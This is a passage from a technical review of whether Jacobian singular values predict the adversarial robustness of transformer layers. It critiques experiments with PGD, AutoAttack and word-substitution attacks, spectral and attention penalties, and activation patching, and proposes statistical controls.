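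They then attacked the networks in two ways. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated gradient steps (20 here) and pulls the image back whenever the total change exceeds a set limit. The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. The table adds a column for the mean σmax multiplied by the number of layers, because the exponent in the theorem is a sum over layers.

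| Network | Layers | Mean σmax | Mean × layers | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, 1 head | 4 | 10.45 | 41.8 | 81.9% | 39.7% | 3.1% |
| Attention, 4 heads | 4 | 18.18 | 72.7 | 82.0% | 40.7% | 3.9% |
| Convolution, 1 kernel | 4 | 9.25 | 37.0 | 84.9% | 49.2% | 8.3% |
| Convolution, 4 kernels | 4 | 9.19 | 36.7 | 85.2% | 49.2% | 3.6% |
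| Attention, 1 head | 8 | 7.17 | 57.4 | 83.6% | 44.2% | 4.0% |
| Attention, 4 heads | 8 | 10.03 | 80.2 | 83.4% | 46.3% | 4.8% |
| Convolution, 1 kernel | 8 | 6.41 | 51.3 | 86.0% | 51.4% | 7.6% |
| Convolution, 4 kernels | 8 | 6.66 | 53.3 | 86.0% | 51.5% | 6.5% |

Networks with a lower mean σmax tend to be more accurate under PGD, with a rank correlation of −0.80, and Wang and Ruan say that the results generally match their theory. But in the closest comparisons, four pairs of networks with the same depth and mixing method, the network with the lower σmax never did better under PGD. Going from one attention head to four raised σmax by 74% at four layers and by 40% at eight, yet accuracy under PGD also rose, by 1.0 and 2.1 percentage points. Differences that small could come from random initialization, but they don't support the idea that a higher σmax makes a network easier to fool.

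The overall correlation therefore comes from comparing attention with convolution and shallow networks with deep ones, which differ in much more than σmax. Clean accuracy, for example, predicts the order of the eight networks under PGD better than σmax does, with a rank correlation of 0.96. That relationship isn't a general rule either. Takahashi et al. (2026) found that a design that subtracts one attention pattern from another focuses better on clean inputs but is more vulnerable to attack (*Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*).

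The theorem does even worse when tested with its own exponent. Multiplying by the number of layers weakens the rank correlation with accuracy under PGD from −0.80 to −0.25. Every eight-layer network withstood PGD better than its four-layer counterpart, even though its larger sum gives it a higher limit on growth.

Wang and Ruan also plotted σmax layer by layer. In all eight networks it was much higher in the first and last layers than in between, as Vo and Tong later found in GPT-2. Wang and Ruan conclude that these two layers are the most critical for robustness. This may be true, but the experiments in the main text varied depth, patch size, the number of heads and the mixing method across the whole network, never in one layer alone. The measurements show where σmax is high, but the link to robustness depends on the theorem.

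Measuring how much each layer amplifies the perturbations from real attacks would have tested whether pixel attacks reach the sensitive directions of these two layers. This test could have used the same eight networks without retraining them.

### Larger networks and the choice of attack

Wang and Ruan also trained 20 larger networks with vectors of 512 numbers. Each layer's Jacobian in these networks is a 65,536 × 65,536 matrix, so they replaced σmax with the upper bound √(‖J‖₁‖J‖∞), averaged over 50 images. Ranking layers by this bound can give a different order than ranking them by σmax.

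In these networks, which design is more robust depends on the attack. For two medium-sized networks with 32 × 32-pixel patches, the average bound was 139 with attention and 79 with convolution. The attention network was more accurate under FGSM, the single-gradient attack of Goodfellow and colleagues (47.8% versus 41.6%), but less accurate under CW (10.3% versus 15.2%). Its higher bound is consistent with the CW result but not the FGSM result.

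Wang and Ruan explain the reversal by attack strength, saying that attention helps against weak attacks and hurts against strong ones. Their abstract gives PGD as an example of a strong attack, but they class it as weak in the larger networks, where it took 7 steps instead of 20 and attention usually did better against it. The attacks also differ in kind, since FGSM limits the change in each pixel, whereas CW keeps the overall length of the change small. σmax is the worst-case gain for changes of a given length, so there is less reason to expect it to predict the damage from an attack with a limit per pixel.

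### Attacked sentences in BERT

In *The Adversarial Conditioning Paradox*, a post in the ICLR blog track, Sapenov and Sapenov (2026) compared the condition number κ on original and attacked sentences. They fine-tuned a 12-layer BERT model on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They attacked the sentences with TextFooler, which swaps words for near-synonyms; PWWS, which takes replacement words from a dictionary; and DeepWordBug, which alters individual characters.

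The AUC reported for each layer is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked sentence has a higher κ than a randomly chosen original. An AUC of 0.5 means κ doesn't separate the two groups.

| Attack | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 | Layer 12 without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.517 | 0.544 | 0.907 | 0.517 |
| PWWS | 0.504 | 0.575 | 0.859 | 0.502 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.847 | 0.545 |

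For TextFooler, the mean κ at layer 12 was 38.5 on attacked sentences and 20.2 on the originals. Odd words and spellings in the attacked sentences might raise κ by themselves, but the same sentences gave almost no signal in the control, the model without fine-tuning (last column).

The slides define κ as σmax/σlow but don't specify which singular value σlow is, which anyone repeating the experiment would need to know. σlow can hardly be the smallest, because BERT is a post-norm model and dividing by the smallest singular value of a full layer Jacobian would give an enormous κ, not 20. If σlow is the tenth-largest singular value, for example, κ measures how steeply the leading values fall.

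The slides also don't report σmax and σlow separately, so κ could be higher on attacked sentences only because σlow is lower. The last layer therefore might not amplify small changes more on attacked sentences than on ordinary ones.

Attacked sentences could have a high κ simply because they lie close to the decision boundary. Fine-tuning trains the model to move sentences towards one of two clusters, so a small change to a sentence halfway between them can move it a long way. The function tanh(3z) is a one-dimensional example, with a slope of 3 at the boundary, z = 0, but only about 0.03 at z = 1. Word-replacement attacks usually stop as soon as the label flips, which tends to leave the attacked sentence just past the boundary. An unaltered review with mixed opinions could lie equally close to it and have an equally high κ.

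Sapenov and Sapenov themselves attribute the high κ to crossing the boundary. The natural control would be unattacked sentences with the same gap between the two class scores, but their slides show none. They recommend κ as an alarm for attacks and describe it as "orthogonal to softmax confidence", but the only other measure they test is the cosine distance between the model's internal vectors, which has an AUC between 0.46 and 0.58. If low confidence identifies the attacked sentences just as well, κ adds nothing to the confidence score that the model already provides.

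An attack that continues after the label flips might leave no such signal. Walter et al. (2026) report in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* that adversarial examples often lie in large, flat regions where the model is confidently wrong. For tanh(3z), these regions are far from z = 0, where the slope is small.

The abstract of *The Adversarial Conditioning Paradox* reports almost the opposite, that κ is lower on attacked text at early layers. It gives AUCs of 0.72 for TextFooler, 0.75 for DeepWordBug and 0.59 for PWWS, though the PWWS result was not statistically significant (p = 0.29). It proposes that attacks succeed along smooth, well-conditioned paths. The early-layer effect does not appear in the slides, where every AUC for layers 1 to 9 lies between 0.50 and 0.58. Neither the abstract nor the slides explain the difference.

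Sample size may partly explain the difference between the abstract's results and the slides'. If the abstract's p-values come from the usual rank test for two groups, they imply only about 20 to 40 sentences per group, whereas the slides give N = 1,000 for each attack. With 30 sentences per group, a measured AUC typically varies by about 0.07 from sample to sample when the true value is 0.5. Chance alone would still rarely produce two results at p = 0.001, so a different σlow, a different model or selecting the best of several layers may also have contributed.

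Cosine distance separated the groups about as well as κ did, although the abstract says that it "fails completely" as a detector. Its reported AUC of about 0.25 becomes about 0.75 when the direction of the test is reversed.

Even if the layer-12 result holds up, it doesn't show which layers amplify perturbations most, because each AUC compares original and attacked sentences within a single layer. A layer that amplified changes a hundredfold on both would have an AUC of 0.5.

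### Penalties on the weight matrices

Training experiments can avoid some of these ambiguities. If two networks have the same design and training data, but only one is trained with a penalty on its Jacobian's singular values, depth or architecture can't explain why one is more robust.

*SpecFormer* adds such a penalty to the training loss of vision transformers:

λ × Σ[σmax²(query) + σmax²(key) + σmax²(value)],

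where the sum covers the three weight matrices of every attention head in every layer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three transformer designs, first without the penalty and then with it. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 2/255 of its range. PGD took only two steps, while AutoAttack combines several stronger attacks.

| Model | Clean accuracy | PGD, 2 steps | AutoAttack |
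|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 93.0% → 96.5% | 31.9% → 52.9% | 9.1% → 10.4% |
| DeiT-S | 92.3% → 95.0% | 30.5% → 52.8% | 16.0% → 17.2% |
| ConViT-S | 93.5% → 95.6% | 38.6% → 57.7% | 22.6% → 21.0% |

The penalty raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points under the two-step attack but changed it by less than 2 points under AutoAttack. On these images, it mostly made successful changes harder to find in two steps, but AutoAttack's more thorough search still found them. Results were better on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, where accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 8.4 points for ViT-B, 0.8 for DeiT-S and 11.0 for ConViT-S.

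The benefit was smaller and less consistent when the networks also trained on attacked images. With pixel changes of up to 8/255, ViT-B's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.3% to 48.8% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 26.1% to 22.8%, and clean accuracy fell from 61.2% to 54.9%.

Yudin and colleagues repeated the *SpecFormer* experiment on CIFAR-100 with ViT-B and ordinary training, averaging over three runs, and found much less benefit. The penalty raised accuracy under four-step PGD only from 27.5% to 28.1%, whereas in the original experiment it raised accuracy under two-step PGD from 14.1% to 27.5%. The unpenalised network was also much more accurate on clean images in the repeat, at 91.1% compared with 78.2% in the original. Part of the original gain may therefore have come from better training in general, which the penalty could no longer provide once the baseline was good.

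Yudin and colleagues also measured σmax for the Jacobian of the whole model after patch embedding and found that the *SpecFormer* penalty hardly changed its average. A network can lower this penalty without becoming less sensitive. Halving the value matrix and doubling the following output matrix leaves the attention step's output unchanged but cuts the value matrix's share of the penalty to a quarter. Similarly, doubling the learned gains of the preceding normalisation compensates for halving all three penalised matrices (query, key and value). Such rescaling might explain why the whole-model σmax barely changed, though they didn't test for it.

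### A penalty on the attention weights

The penalty that Yudin and colleagues propose acts on the attention weights themselves. It follows from their bound for one attention head,

σmax ≤ ‖V‖ (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖m),

where P is the table of attention weights, X holds the normalised token vectors, and V and A are the head's value matrix and combined query–key matrix. The factor m is the largest singular value of the softmax derivative, taken for the token where it is greatest.

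Suppose there are 100 tokens, ‖V‖ and ‖A‖ are 1, and ‖X‖² is 100, the most that 100 vectors of length 1 can give. The bound then depends entirely on where attention goes:

| Attention pattern | ‖P‖ | m | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token attends equally to all 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 3 |
| Every token splits its attention between the same two | 7.1 | 0.5 | 107 |
| Every token attends to the same one | 10 | 0 | 10 |

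The bound of Castin and colleagues does not depend on the attention pattern, so it is 39 in all three cases. It is tighter for the second pattern and looser for the other two. On ImageNet photographs, Yudin and colleagues found that their own bound was tighter across the heads and layers of a large vision transformer.

The JaSMin penalty sums log[p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂)] over all heads and layers, where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest attention weights of the token for which the expression is greatest. The expression in brackets is an upper limit on that token's contribution to m. It is 0.5 for two equal weights, 0.18 for weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.01 for 100 equal weights. Training therefore pushes each token to attend either almost entirely to one token or to many tokens. A second version of JaSMin favours attention spread evenly over at least k tokens.

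These are the CIFAR-100 results for pixel changes of up to 2/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 4 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.05% | 46.64% | 27.47% | 2.10% |
| With the *SpecFormer* penalty | 90.06% | 44.90% | 28.08% | 3.05% |
| With JaSMin, first version | 88.83% | 48.28% | 32.58% | 3.62% |
| With JaSMin, second version, k = 10 | 91.08% | 48.90% | 30.29% | 2.45% |

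JaSMin considerably lowered the whole-model σmax and raised accuracy under every attack in the table, and the second version did so without losing clean accuracy. But the network still misclassified more than 96% of the images under AutoAttack. On Imagenette, the version with k = 70 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 6.9% to 12.0%, but lowered it under FGSM from 70.1% to 66.3% and on clean images from 98.0% to 96.4%.

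Smaller derivatives can also weaken the attacks used to test them. Yudin and colleagues show that the training gradients for the query and key weights shrink towards zero as m does. The gradient of the attention pattern with respect to the pixels also includes the softmax derivative, so it gives an attacker little information about how to redirect attention. Suppose a token's scores for two others differ by 10. The higher-scoring one gets a weight of 0.99995, and the derivative of that weight with respect to the score difference is about 0.00005. A small step therefore barely changes the weights, but reducing the difference by 10 would make them equal. AutoAttack's results are more trustworthy here than those of FGSM or a few steps of PGD because it includes a search that doesn't use gradients.

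### A penalty on every attention derivative

*ART* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) penalises the derivatives of attention more directly. It computes an upper limit on the size of the partial derivative of each output entry of an attention step with respect to each input entry, over a set of possible inputs. The Attention-Regularized Transformer (ART) adds the sum of these limits across all layers to the training loss. The sum of the absolute entries of a matrix is never smaller than its σmax, so a low sum guarantees a low worst-case gain for the attention step before the output matrix is applied.

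Their penalty produced the most striking results of the three. They fine-tuned BERT on IMDB film reviews and on QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, and attacked 1,000 test examples from each.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Ordinary | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| IMDB | ART | 91.9% | 85.3% | 72.9% | 78.3% |
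| QNLI | Ordinary | 90.6% | 5.8% | 3.5% | 10.9% |
| QNLI | ART | 90.7% | 64.5% | 43.4% | 42.3% |

Misleading gradients are a less likely explanation for these results than for the image results, because TextFooler ranks words by how much the model's score changes when it deletes them. Bouri and colleagues incorrectly describe it as relying on gradients. The ranking could still mislead the search if deletions hardly change the model's scores. Testing the model on sentences created by attacking the ordinary model, or trying every permitted replacement in short texts, would help rule this out.

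The image results are harder to interpret. For the small vision transformer ViT-S on CIFAR-10, ART raised accuracy from 45.6% to 51.2% under FGSM and from 22.4% to 48.3% under two-step PGD, while clean accuracy fell from 87.1% to 85.1%. Bouri and colleagues argue that a penalty on first-order derivatives should help most against single-step attacks and less against PGD, but the gain under PGD was more than four times as large. On CIFAR-100, the same model was slightly more accurate under PGD (26.3%) than under FGSM (25.5%). Two steps should normally do more damage than one within the same perturbation limit, so this result suggests that the gradients are a poor guide for the attack or that its steps are too small. Bouri and colleagues did not use AutoAttack on images.

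The comparison with other methods may mix attacks of different strengths. Bouri and colleagues state a limit of 8/255 on pixel changes, but their figures for the ordinary and *SpecFormer* networks are identical to those in the *SpecFormer* paper, which used 2/255. If both statements are correct, they tested ART against a much stronger attack than the one used for the other methods, and the comparison understates its advantage. For another design, ConViT-Ti, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 87.8% to 97.1%. A penalty on sensitivity seems unlikely to do that alone, so the training probably differed in other ways too.

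ART reduced the sum of the limits in every layer of a vision transformer. In layer 6 it fell from 833.38 to 0.0408, about 20,000-fold. A sum this small would mean that attention in that layer hardly responds to its input, and that the attention sub-block mostly passes its input along the skip connection. But part of the fall could be rescaling, because the limits don't include the output matrix, which can grow as the value matrix shrinks. Measuring σmax between the sub-block's input and output in the residual stream would show how much of the reduction is real.

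### From a penalty to a cause, and from a network to a layer

Yudin and colleagues' experiment comes closest to showing that lower amplification makes a network more robust. They changed only the penalty, trained several copies, checked that the whole-model σmax had fallen, and found higher accuracy under attack. Their result can't be explained by the differences between attention and convolution that complicate Wang and Ruan's correlation. *SpecFormer* and ART show that adding a penalty can raise accuracy under some attacks, but the repeat of the *SpecFormer* experiment suggests that *SpecFormer*'s gains may not come from a lower σmax.

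Even for JaSMin, the lower σmax may not be the cause of the added robustness. The penalty also changes which patches the network attends to, and that alone might make the network harder to fool. Robustness also depends on the gap between the top two class scores. If a penalty halved both the gap and its gradient, the shortest attack would stay about as long as before, although the measured σmax could be half as large. Lowering σmax by the same amount with two unrelated penalties could separate these effects. If σmax is the cause, both penalties should improve robustness by a similar amount when the score gap is equal.

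Each of the three penalties adds up contributions from all layers, so none of them can test a ranking of layers. A direct test would train one copy of the network for each layer, with a penalty on that layer alone, adjusted so that σmax falls by the same percentage in every copy. If Wang and Ruan are right about the first and last layers, the copies with a penalty there should gain the most accuracy under a strong attack. One of their eight-layer networks would need eight training runs for each random start, plus one without a penalty. The test would also need to record σmax in every layer of every copy, because the other layers can adapt during training. For example, if the penalty makes the first layer stretch changes less, the second could learn to stretch them more and cancel the effect.

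## Checking a ranking with real perturbations

We can check a Jacobian ranking by perturbing a trained model and seeing whether the damage grows in the highest-ranked layers. This takes much less computation than training a separate copy of the network for every layer. The check has four steps: finding how large a change J can describe, injecting changes at every layer, restoring clean activations layer by layer, and comparing the results with the ranking and with simple baselines.

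### How far the linear prediction holds

For a layer f with input x, choose a direction for δ and increase its length from about 0.01% of ‖x‖ to ‖x‖ itself. At each size, compute

error = ‖f(x + δ) − f(x) − Jδ‖/‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖.

The earlier example of x³ near x = 1 shows the usual pattern:

| δ | Predicted change | Actual change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.003003 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.0303 | 1% |
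| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.331 | 9% |
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 57% |

At small sizes the error is proportional to δ, because the terms that J leaves out grow with the square of δ. If the error levels off at, say, 20% as δ shrinks, the computed J is wrong, perhaps because the program held the attention weights fixed. If the error rises again at the smallest sizes, rounding is the cause. One can define the linear range as the largest size with an error below 10%. This range differs between layers and directions, so the test should include the direction of σmax and the changes that real typos cause, as well as random noise.

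Swapping a token usually moves the input far outside this range. Two unrelated token vectors of equal length are nearly perpendicular, so their difference is about 1.41 times as long as either one. The vectors inside a model are also far apart. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) gives a mean distance of 81.59 between two real activations at the input of layer 6, which is a useful scale for judging the size of an injected change. A typo can split one token into several, so that the two inputs have different lengths. There is then no δ to multiply by J until someone decides which tokens correspond.

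*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack experiment that shows how unreliable the first-order prediction is for token swaps. The attack, HotFlip, uses the gradient of the loss with respect to a token's vector to shortlist the replacements predicted to raise the loss most. It then tries each one and keeps the best. In this experiment, HotFlip could replace up to 30% of the tokens in GPT-2's input.

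| Replacement tokens | Mean loss |
|---|---|
| None (original text) | 3.92 |
| Random tokens | 8.52 |
| HotFlip, gradient's first choice only | 8.91 |
| HotFlip, best of 50 shortlisted | 11.03 |
| HotFlip, best of 100 shortlisted | 11.65 |

The gradient's first choice did only slightly better than a random token, while trying 50 candidates did much better. The comparison isn't exact, because HotFlip keeps an edit only if it raises the loss, so trying only one candidate probably left more tokens unchanged. Still, the gradient was more useful for finding good candidates than for choosing among them.

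Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, tested whether a first-order approximation could predict when rewording a question leads to a wrong answer. They gave Qwen3-32B 500 multiple-choice questions, each reworded in six ways. Of the 2,394 rewrites of questions that the model had answered correctly, 193 led to a wrong answer. To predict these failures, they multiplied the change in the last token's vector halfway through the model by the gradient of the gap between the right answer's score and each wrong answer's score. This gave an AUC of 0.683, compared with 0.869 for the gap on the original question alone. The linear approximation almost never predicted that the gap would close. Hu and colleagues point out that they used a single token at a single depth, so the changes at other tokens may matter as much as the size of the change.

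For larger changes, one can average J along the straight line between the two inputs:

f(x + δ) − f(x) = (average of J(x + tδ) for t from 0 to 1) × δ.

For a smooth function, the Jacobian averaged along the path and multiplied by the perturbation gives the exact change in output. For x³ between 1 and 2, the average of the derivative 3x² is 7, which is the actual change. In practice, estimating the average takes one Jacobian-vector product at each of perhaps 10 or 20 points. Hu and colleagues found that a path average described the effect of replacing one internal vector better than a single gradient did. A larger discrepancy remained between the effect of replacing that vector and the effect of rewording the whole question.

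J can also underestimate the effect of larger perturbations because the model absorbs small ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, perturbed early layers of six language models and found activation plateaus, regions where small changes have little effect downstream. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that GPT-2's output probabilities shifted sharply only after more than 40% of an activation was replaced. A Jacobian computed on a plateau describes the weak response there but doesn't show where the plateau ends.

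### Injecting changes of equal size

The second step is to disturb each layer's input and measure the effect on the model's output probabilities. Residual vectors usually get longer with depth, so noise of a fixed length is a much larger disturbance in an early layer than in a late one. *Rectified Looped Transformer* (2026) uses a recipe that corrects for this:

x + ρ × RMS(x) × z,

where RMS(x) is the root-mean-square size of the token vector's entries and z is Gaussian noise with variance 1. The noise is then about ρ times as long as the token's own vector. To keep the vector's length fixed as well, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotate it towards a chosen direction. A rotation of 5.7° changes the vector by about 10% of its length.

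Each layer should receive three kinds of change with the same relative size:

| Change | How to make it | Measure to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Gaussian noise | Average gain |
| Worst direction | The input direction of σmax, from power iteration | Relative gain |
| Natural | The difference between the layer's inputs on original and corrupted text, rescaled | Gain along that change |

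Random noise alone isn't a sufficient control, because a model's sensitivity depends on the direction of the perturbation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the most responsive directions they tried were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive, measured by the shift in output probabilities. They also used a control suited to natural changes, the average difference between the activations of randomly paired texts, which varies in the same directions as real activations but has no particular meaning. If a typo's direction shifts the output no more than this control does, the layer isn't especially sensitive to typos.

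The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a common measure of the shift in output probabilities. For small changes, it grows with the square of the change. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) confirms this by comparing KL with the loss on the correct token, which changes in direct proportion. For example, if two words each have a probability of 50%, moving them to 51% and 49% gives a KL of 0.0002, and moving them to 52% and 48% gives 0.0008. Averaging KL directly therefore lets a few texts with large shifts dominate the result, so it is better to take the square root for each text first.

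Noise added at one layer's input also passes through every later layer, so the resulting damage doesn't measure that layer's effect alone. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) added noise to each of a model's 40 layers in turn. Mean accuracy was 20.2% with noise at the first layer and 71.9% with noise at the last. Position alone could produce this difference, because noise at the first layer can grow through all 40 layers, compared with only one for noise at the last.

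Two separate runs can isolate a layer's effect. The first injects a change at the layer's input. The second injects a change of the same relative size at the layer's output, in the direction the output moved in the first run. If the square root of KL is 0.06 for the first run and 0.04 for the second, the layer enlarged the change by a factor of 1.5 relative to the residual stream. For small changes, this ratio equals the relative gain along the injected direction, so a large mismatch with the gain computed from J suggests a mistake or a change outside the linear range.

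*LayerTracer* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead masks the output of one layer's attention step, or adds noise to it, and compares the model's final probabilities with the undisturbed ones using the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. It calls the layer with the largest divergence the "vulnerable layer". The paper applies the method to Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using 500 examples from one dataset. In the smallest model, the early and late layers were clearly more sensitive than the middle ones, while in the 8B and 14B models sensitivity varied less across layers.

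These results don't show which layers amplify changes. Masking removes everything the attention step contributes, so a layer with a large attention output can rank first even if it shrinks every incoming change. The noise had the same amplitude in every layer, so its relative size differed between layers. Wu and colleagues measure flatness by the standard deviation of the divergences, which halves if every divergence halves. Part of the apparent flattening may therefore reflect only smaller divergences overall in larger models.

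### Restoring clean activations

Activation patching works in the opposite direction. Instead of adding an error, it removes one from a run that has gone wrong:

1. Run the model on the original text and save the vectors at every layer.
2. Run it on the corrupted text and record the probability of the right answer.
3. Run the corrupted text again, but replace the output of one layer at chosen tokens with the saved vectors.
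4. Compute the recovery, (patched − corrupted)/(original − corrupted).

If the probability of the right answer is 0.8 on the original text, 0.2 on the corrupted text and 0.65 after patching, the recovery is 75%.

Replacing every token's vector at one layer makes all later layers identical to the original run, so the next-token prediction recovers fully whichever layer you choose. Replacing only the misspelled word's vectors is more informative, because recovery is high in early layers and falls once attention has carried the error to other tokens. The fall shows where the error spread, but a different layer may have enlarged it.

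A variant of patching tests amplification more directly. Let x be the layer's input on the original text and x′ its input on the corrupted text. Keep x′, but replace what the layer adds to it with what it added in the original run:

patched output = x′ + [f(x) − x].

This differs from the original output f(x) by exactly x′ − x, so the patched layer passes the error on with a gain of 1. The patch will usually improve the model's output if the layer had been amplifying the error, and make it worse if the layer had been shrinking the error. There can be exceptions because later layers may respond more to some directions than to others. Repeating the patch for every layer gives a ranking to compare with the Jacobian's.

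Both kinds of patching need texts whose tokens correspond one to one. Typos can change the number of tokens, so Chan and colleagues used patching only for token replacements and shuffling. For natural errors, one can select misspellings that keep the token count.

Two controls show whether the procedure works. Restoring every layer at once gives a ceiling, and inserting random vectors gives a floor. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, treated a model's patching results as confirmed only if restoring all layers repaired at least 80% of the failures. Gemma-2-9B (60%) and Qwen2.5-7B (67%) did not meet that threshold. A third control, random steps of the same length as the correction, tests whether the correction's direction matters. In 72 of the failures they studied, Hu and colleagues moved the last token's vector at layer 54 halfway back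 to its value on the original question. This corrected 51.4% of the answers, compared with 2.8% for random steps.

### How much agreement is enough

The last step is to compute Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, between the layers' damage and each of σmax, average gain and relative gain. ρ is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other. With 32 independent layers, ρ falls outside ±0.35 about 5% of the time for unrelated rankings, so a weaker correlation is not significant at the 5% level. For the 12 layers of GPT-2, the threshold is about ±0.59.

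Neighbouring layers aren't independent, because both gain and damage tend to change gradually with depth. If a is the correlation between neighbouring layers' values in one series and b is the same for the other, a common approximation for the effective number of layers is

N(1 − ab)/(1 + ab).

| Correlation between neighbours, both series | Effective number, out of 32 | ρ needed at the 5% level |
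|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 7 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 3 to 4 | None is high enough |

Labiosa and colleagues estimate that their layer profiles typically contain only three to five effectively independent points. With four, even a perfect match would occur by chance too often to be convincing (two-sided probability 8%). Testing more models is therefore more useful than finding a high correlation in one. Six unrelated models would all give correlations of the same sign by chance only about 3% of the time.

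The Jacobian also has to do better than measures that need no derivatives. Depth is the most important of these. Suppose σmax correlates at 0.6 with damage, but being close to the input correlates at 0.7 with σmax and at 0.8 with damage. The partial correlation, which removes the influence of depth, is

(0.6 − 0.7 × 0.8)/√((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.8²)) ≈ 0.09.

Almost all of the apparent success came from the layers' positions. The same calculation works for the norm of the residual stream, which affects σmax through normalisation and takes one forward pass to measure.

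An untrained copy of the model is a third baseline. If its σmax profile predicts damage in the trained model equally well, the prediction comes from the architecture, not from what the layers have learned. Training does change how layers interact. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous one added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between the two additions. The pattern was absent in OLMo 7B after 5% of its training and had appeared by 21%. This pattern is also a reason to test pairs of adjacent layers, because the second layer may undo growth in the first.

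Three gain measures and three kinds of injected change give nine correlations. If they were independent, at least one would pass a 5% test by chance 37% of the time. The experimenter should therefore choose the main comparison before looking at the results.

### Where representations shift and where repair works

Labiosa and colleagues asked whether the layers whose representations shift most are also responsible for errors. They tested five models on GSM8K maths problems corrupted with typos, scanning errors, homophones and three other kinds of noise. At each layer, they measured the cosine distance between the average vectors for the clean and corrupted text, and how many failures patching that layer repaired.

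The comparison was considered confirmed in two models, and in both, the layers that shifted more tended to be those where patching helped less (ρ = −0.88 for Phi-3.5 and −0.72 for Llama-3-8B). In Phi-3.5, patching worked best in layers 1 to 8, although the distances for failed and successful problems differed most in layers 28 to 32. Results for the other three models are less clear. Their ρ values were −0.75 for Mistral, 0.03 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.39 for Gemma-2-9B, and all three fell short of the 80% ceiling.

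These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Labiosa and colleagues report p < 0.001 for both confirmed models, but with five independent points, even a perfect ranking has a two-sided p-value of 0.017. Depth may also explain part of the result. When a model writes out a long solution, each new token attends to the problem's tokens in every layer. A patch at layer 20 leaves information from the corrupted text in the first 19 layers, while a patch at layer 2 leaves it in only the first. Recovery could therefore fall with depth even if all layers amplified errors equally. In Llama-3 the distance rises with depth, so this effect alone would produce a negative correlation.

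The result also doesn't count against ranking layers by their Jacobians, because the distance at each layer reflects all the layers up to that point. If an error has length 1 after the first layer and length 5 after each of the next three, only the second layer amplified it, but all three have the same large distance. Comparing each layer's distance with the previous layer's would come closer to measuring its gain.

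A large shift doesn't necessarily cause many errors either. For three other kinds of typo, the distance at the last layer was about five times as large in Llama-3-8B as in Phi-3.5, yet Llama kept 87% to 90% of its correct answers while Phi kept 60% to 72%.

### Predicting failures from growth

*Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) examined how perturbations grow from layer to layer. It paired 677 GSM8K problems with versions that changed only the characters' names or the format of the numbers, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". Mistral-7B solved the original but not the variant in 45.1% of pairs, Llama-3-8B in 33.5% and Qwen2.5-7B in 28.8%.

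Their Cascading Amplification Index uses the logit lens, which converts each layer's vector into word probabilities as if it were the last layer's. For each pair of problems, they compute the JS divergence between the two sets of probabilities at every layer. The index is the share of layers at which this divergence increases, counting only from the first layer where the most probable word differs.

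| Model | Mean index, answer flipped | Mean index, answer stable | AUC | Failures repaired by patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.616 | 0.545 | 0.679 | 3 of 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.548 | 0.511 | 0.593 | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.500 | 0.472 | 0.560 | 0 of 60 |

The differences are statistically significant but small, and even Mistral's AUC is closer to 0.5 than to 1. The index doesn't account for the size of each increase, so a rise of 0.0001 counts as much as a rise of 0.5. It also gives only one number per problem, so it can't be used to rank layers.

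Han and colleagues conclude from the patching results that failures are localised in Llama and spread out in Mistral and Qwen. For Qwen, this seems inconsistent with another of their experiments, in which switching off the MLP step of a single layer repaired 29 of the 60 failures. It is strange that removing part of a layer often helps when restoring its clean vectors never does. Rewriting "$5" as "5 dollars" can shift the position of every later token, so misaligned vectors might explain this. Restoring all the layers at once would show whether the patching worked.

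Hu and colleagues come closer to testing amplification. They measured the gain between layers 52 and 54 of Qwen3-32B by taking the difference between the original and reworded questions' vectors and dividing its length after the layers by its length before them. This gives the gain for the real perturbation without computing a Jacobian. Combined with the answer gap and the size of the incoming difference, the gain predicted failures with an AUC of 0.953, compared with 0.869 for the answer gap alone. When the same question had both failed and successful rewrites, the failed one had the higher gain in 78% of comparisons.

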